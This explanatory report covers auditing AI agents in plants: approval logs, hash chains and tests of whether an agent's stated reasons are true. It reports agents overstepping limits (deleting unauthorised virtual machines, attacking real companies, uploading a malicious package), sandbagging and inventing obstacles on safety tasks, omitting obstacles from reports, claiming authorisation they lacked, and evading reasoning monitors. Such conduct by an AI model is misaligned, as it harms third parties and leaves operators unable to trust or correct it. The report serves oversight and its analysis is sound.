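The log has to record the agent's request separately from the command the software sends, so that a reader can tell whether the agent forgot something or the framework was faulty. Each action also needs its own identifier, or two approvals in one reply will look like a single approval.

An approved action that never happens produces no entry, so the software should list every approval as open until the action's effect is observed, the approval expires or a new decision closes it. Deng and colleagues write this set of open approvals as $P(\tau)$, and operators could keep the list on the screen.

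The decision and its conditions must also come from the same approval. Suppose one operator approves opening a valve at pressures below 3.2 bar. Another approves it up to 3.9 bar, with extra precautions, and then withdraws that approval. If a program checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval covers the current pressure, it might open the valve at 3.8 bar, even though the only approval still in force doesn't cover that pressure. Santos-Grueiro built a similar case from support tickets, and the software allowed the change when it did not check that the facts belonged together.

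The command needs its exact values too. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether a log mentions an action from whether it holds enough detail to reconstruct it. The entry "Opened V-12" would mention the action but not allow someone to reconstruct it, because it omits how far V-12 was opened.

### Tamper-evident logs

The usual way to protect a log is a hash chain. Each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. If someone changes a recorded approval, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so an outside party should regularly receive the latest one.

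In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built such a log. In their tests, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and added about 48 millionths of a second per event, which is negligible beside the time a model takes to answer. But they state that completeness is not a goal. The chain protects only the entries it receives, so it cannot reveal an event that never reached it.

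This gap is serious when the agent's framework writes its own log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's framework omit a message in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check because the framework had falsified them before sealing them. None of the 16 frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

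Groups of three people who read the records carefully and decided by majority noticed only 37% of the altered ones. A program that compared the log with a second one, written outside the framework, caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. These were short programming tasks, but the principle should apply to a plant, which often already has an independent record in its database of measurements.

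Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates the use of such records with an invented email example. The agent's signed log lists three messages, but the mail server delivered four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used its account, and the logs don't show which. The same uncertainty would arise if a control system recorded four valve movements and the agent's log listed three, which is another reason to give the agent its own account.

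Zhao also points out that one well-documented exception refutes a claim such as "an operator approves every changeover". Supporting the claim requires a record that would have captured any exception. The best source for that record is the system that receives the commands, and Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that this system sign a receipt for each command.

A plant could test its approval gate in an afternoon with a spare valve or a digital twin. Engineers would approve an action once and refuse it once from the same starting state. They would also approve two actions together, change the pressure after an approval, and press stop while a request is on the screen. After each trial, they would compare the agent's log, the approval record and the controller's record with the position of the valve.

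## Whether an agent's stated plan and reasons are true

Such a trial can show that the valve moved as the operator approved, but not why the agent planned to open it or whether the agent had correctly identified the equipment it was operating. An agent's account can be untrue in three ways, which the plan for the two feed pumps illustrates.

| What is untrue | Example | What a log of commands reveals |
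|---|---|---|
| The plan differs from what the agent does | The plan has pump B starting once the flow is steady, but the agent starts it at once | The difference, if the log also holds the approved plan |
| The stated reason did not drive the choice | The plan cites a worn pump, but the agent was responding to an old note asking for more use of pump B | Nothing, because the commands are the same either way |
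| The plan rests on a false belief | The agent takes the control system for a digital twin and expects no real pump to move | That a real pump started, but not what the agent believed |

An investigator can find the false belief in the last row only if the plan record lists it as an assumption or someone has saved the agent's written reasoning.

### Substituted actions and missing obstacles

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an agent departing from its instructions. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. It could not find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking and stopped the programs running on them. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work. Comparing the authorised names with the commands would reveal the substitution, and an approval gate that made this comparison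 could have prevented it.

The comparison requires a plan that states its decision unambiguously. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) measured how often agents in social simulations acted against their stated decisions. The rate varied about tenfold depending on whether software guessed the decision from the agent's free text or read it from an explicit tag. The agents mostly carried out their decisions, but those decisions often didn't follow from their reasoning. An operator who reads an agent's reasoning about a worn pump may therefore expect a different command from the one the agent sends, which is another reason to put the exact commands in a separate field.

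Agents can also leave things out when they report on finished work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked them, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The models' system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls the obstacles "known", so the models had apparently encountered them.

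Suppose an agent checks whether pump B is ready, gets no reading from the pump's oil-pressure sensor, and reports that the pump is available. A log of only successful commands would not show the missing reading, so the log has to include failed requests too. The plant's software could copy these into the report automatically. It is also worth instructing the agent to list them, but this relies on the agent whose report is in doubt.

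OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model sometimes failed to tell users accurately what it had and hadn't done, according to Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns*.

### Changing one reading to test a reason

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Nobody can observe that process directly in a language model, so researchers mostly look for inconsistencies in behaviour. *Position* (2026), a paper about making language models more consistent, describes one such test. Testers change the factors that the written reasoning presents as decisive, then check whether the model behaves as that reasoning implied.

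Suppose an agent proposes cutting a reactor's feed by 10% and says the reason is that the reactor is at 66 °C, three degrees above normal. Engineers change the temperature in the saved inputs to 63 °C and rerun the same model version on a computer not connected to the plant. The rerun can have four main results.

| Action at 63 °C | Reason given at 63 °C | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the feed alone | The temperature is normal | The temperature mattered, and the original reason was probably true |
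| Leaves the feed alone | Something unrelated to temperature | The temperature mattered, but the second explanation leaves it out |
| Cuts the feed | The reactor is too warm | The agent is not using the value it cites |
| Cuts the feed | Pump A is vibrating | The temperature was not decisive, and the original reason may have been an excuse |

One pair of runs proves little, because a model's output varies. If the agent cuts the feed in 18 of 20 runs at 66 °C and in 2 of 20 at 63 °C, the temperature clearly matters. If the figures are 18 and 17, it hardly does. (Feature attribution also measures the influence of inputs, but it doesn't compare that influence with what the agent wrote.)

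A true reason can fail this test. Pump A's vibration and the reactor's high temperature might each be enough to justify the cut, in which case removing only one changes nothing. Engineers would have to remove each separately and then both together. They would also have to keep the readings plausible. A reactor at 63 °C with its cooling valve fully open might look like a sensor fault, and the agent would then be responding to the inconsistency. A digital twin could supply consistent readings, but doing so would change more than one input.

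The test should also cover inputs that the agent did not mention. Suppose the agent's instructions include a remark that the site is over its energy budget. If the agent cuts the feed only when the remark is present, but always writes that the reactor is too warm, its explanation omits something that affected the decision. An engineer who tested only the temperature might miss this.

### Hints that models used but did not mention

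The best-known experiments work this way, with a planted hint in place of the energy budget. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises two early ones from 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed that models could pick an answer because of a superficial cue in the question and then write reasoning that justified it on other grounds. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. A model that still answers correctly after a mistake is inserted may not have been using that reasoning.

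Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, extended the hint test to models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases but, in five of six sets of tasks, mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

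Those figures come from two models that are long out of date, and they measure only whether an explanation mentions a hint. An explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete, but the rest of it may still be true. A hint is also so easy to use that the model doesn't need to write about it. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that written reasoning may be highly informative despite such omissions. A model is more likely to need written reasoning when it has to work through a long calculation.

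*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found inconsistencies without planting hints. Some models gave the same answer to a question and its reverse, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. An engineer could try this test by asking an agent whether reactor 1 is riskier to adjust than reactor 2, and then whether reactor 2 is riskier than reactor 1. If the agent answers yes to both, it will have given two plausible explanations, at least one of which is wrong.

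In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations in 24 simulated settings that measure how well someone who reads a model's reasoning can tell what the model is doing. Researchers call this monitorability. OpenAI found that monitoring the reasoning was far more effective than monitoring outputs alone. Monitorability differs from faithfulness because, as *Lie to Me* (2026) points out, a model can write nothing false and still be hard to monitor if it omits an important factor.

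Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, divide monitorability into legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. The frontier models they tested at Google DeepMind scored highly on both. An engineer could check the coverage of a plan record by reading the agent's reasons with the commands hidden and trying to predict what the agent will do. But a false but well-written justification would also pass this check, and Emmons and colleagues present their measure as a complement to tests on deliberately evasive models.

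The newest results are mixed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an arithmetic experiment in which researchers intervened on a model's internal processing and found that, in larger models, the written reasoning did help produce the answer. OpenAI, however, found that the stated purpose of a coding task affected GPT-6 Astra's performance, and that the model's reasoning mostly did not show this influence. On matched tasks that differed only in their described purpose, the model completed about 16% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when researchers presented the work as improving AI capabilities, and about 10% when they presented it as safety research, as Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

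In real safety research, the same model had reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the model may find such tasks suspicious but not want to refuse them openly. If an agent reports that it cannot test a safety valve, the operator should check whether the obstacle is real.

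### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

An agent can follow its plan exactly and still do damage if it is wrong about where it is. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model attacks a fictional target to find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them it.

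Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the real public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, whose fictional company had nearly the same name.

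In the third incident, an unreleased research model attacked neighbouring systems after its target shut down. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but this may have been luck, because the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up eight times, but the command for giving up did not work.

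An agent in a plant needs a working way to abandon its task. When Anthropic replayed the third incident with an option to end the task without penalty, the research model always took it within four turns of finding its target dead. Like the model in the original incident, the agents in the simulated acetone plant had no such command.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents. Saved transcripts recorded what the models had done, but the reasoning in them still misled readers, including Anthropic. In July the company had stated that the models appeared to attack real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. In September it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. (The assessment is still a company's account of its own models, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.)

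### Evidence that changed the words but not the actions

Anthropic reached its revised view partly through a version of the temperature test. It replayed the Mythos 5 run from just before the model committed to uploading the package, and edited the preceding output to make it clearer that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its assigned environment stayed at about 45%.

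If the model had been acting mainly because it believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. The belief still mattered, though. When an added line stated outright that the server was live on the public internet, the model never continued with the original upload, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. Any remaining doubt about whether the server was real seems to have been enough for it to go ahead.

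Opus 4.7's stated reason did better. The model had written that the company was real and that attacking it was part of the exercise. If this was its true reason, evidence about whether the attack was permitted should matter more than evidence about whether the company was real.

| Added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
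| A notice that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A forceful note from the user that prohibits access | 0% |

This pattern fits the reason the model gave, but the belief behind that reason had no basis. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorisation, it said yes in 75% of cases. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not. A plan record should therefore name the person or document that authorises an action and the equipment covered, because a bare "authorised: yes" makes it easy for an agent to claim authorisation it does not have.

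An agent may also misread a reply to its request for permission. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated networks, where the model often asked before attacking and received an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the message was probably automated (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). In a plant, the approval gate should determine whether a reply counts as approval, so that the agent cannot release a command based on its own interpretation.

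Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had dismissed. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of output without the earlier conversation, judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. A plant could therefore give its readings to a fresh copy of the model that has not seen the plan, and ask only what they show. The copy would not be influenced by the plan, though it would have the same gaps in knowledge as the original.

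When Anthropic added a note to the Mythos 5 transcript restricting the model to the systems named in its task, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the note was the last thing it had read, but in 40% if the note came three turns earlier. Written instructions to stay within operating limits could lose their effect in the same way during a long shift, whereas limits in the control software would not.

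All these replays are limited because edited transcripts do not perfectly reproduce the original conditions and other AI models classified most of the results. Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were fake. They were right in this test, so it is hard to know how they would behave if they were wrong.

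### How much weight stated reasons can bear

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on a model's written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) presents it as a new but fragile opportunity for safety. People can read it, and it sometimes reveals a mistake before the mistake has any effect. The alternatives are immature. Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal state can produce made-up explanations. Despite its experience with Mythos 5, the company puts more trust in written reasoning and follow-up questions, because researchers have more practice at interpreting them.

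*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. According to *Position*, critics argue that nothing guarantees that the text reflects how the model made its decision, so it can be imprecise, fragile and misleading. The hint experiments support the claim that there is no such guarantee, and the Mythos 5 incident supports the claim that the text can mislead. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs would have flagged only about 1% of that model's actions when it was given the reasoning, but about 50% when it was given only the instructions, actions and results. This is consistent with the finding that automated judges of medical agents did no better overall when they were given the agents' reasons.

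A model's written reasoning may become less useful if developers change how they build or train models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that some designs let a model reason in internal numbers instead of words, and that training could make the words less informative. OpenAI reports that in some adversarial tests, its recent models can evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly when testers instruct them to.

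These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses of the same text. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a safety case for the feed pumps relied on the agent correctly explaining why it proposes pump B, one false but convincing explanation could invalidate it. An argument based on the operating limits, the approval gate and the independent safety system would hold even if all the agent's reasons were false. Engineers can test a safety case by removing every sentence that relies on the agent's explanations and seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

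Operators can still use an agent's stated reasons as grounds for doubting a plan, but not for trusting it. If the agent writes that it could not read the oil pressure and assumed it was normal, the operator has good reason to refuse the plan or check the pump. If it writes that everything is normal, the operator has learned very little and should rely on the instruments. This rule causes some delay, because operators will sometimes refuse a sound plan over a harmless doubt.

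If admitting doubts leads to refusals, and the supplier trains the agent on how often operators approve its plans, the agent may learn to leave the doubts out. Its approval rate would then rise, and the plant might conclude that the agent had improved. A buyer could reduce this risk by contractually barring the supplier from training on approval rates, and by regularly disconnecting a sensor on a simulated pump to check whether the agent still reports the disconnection.
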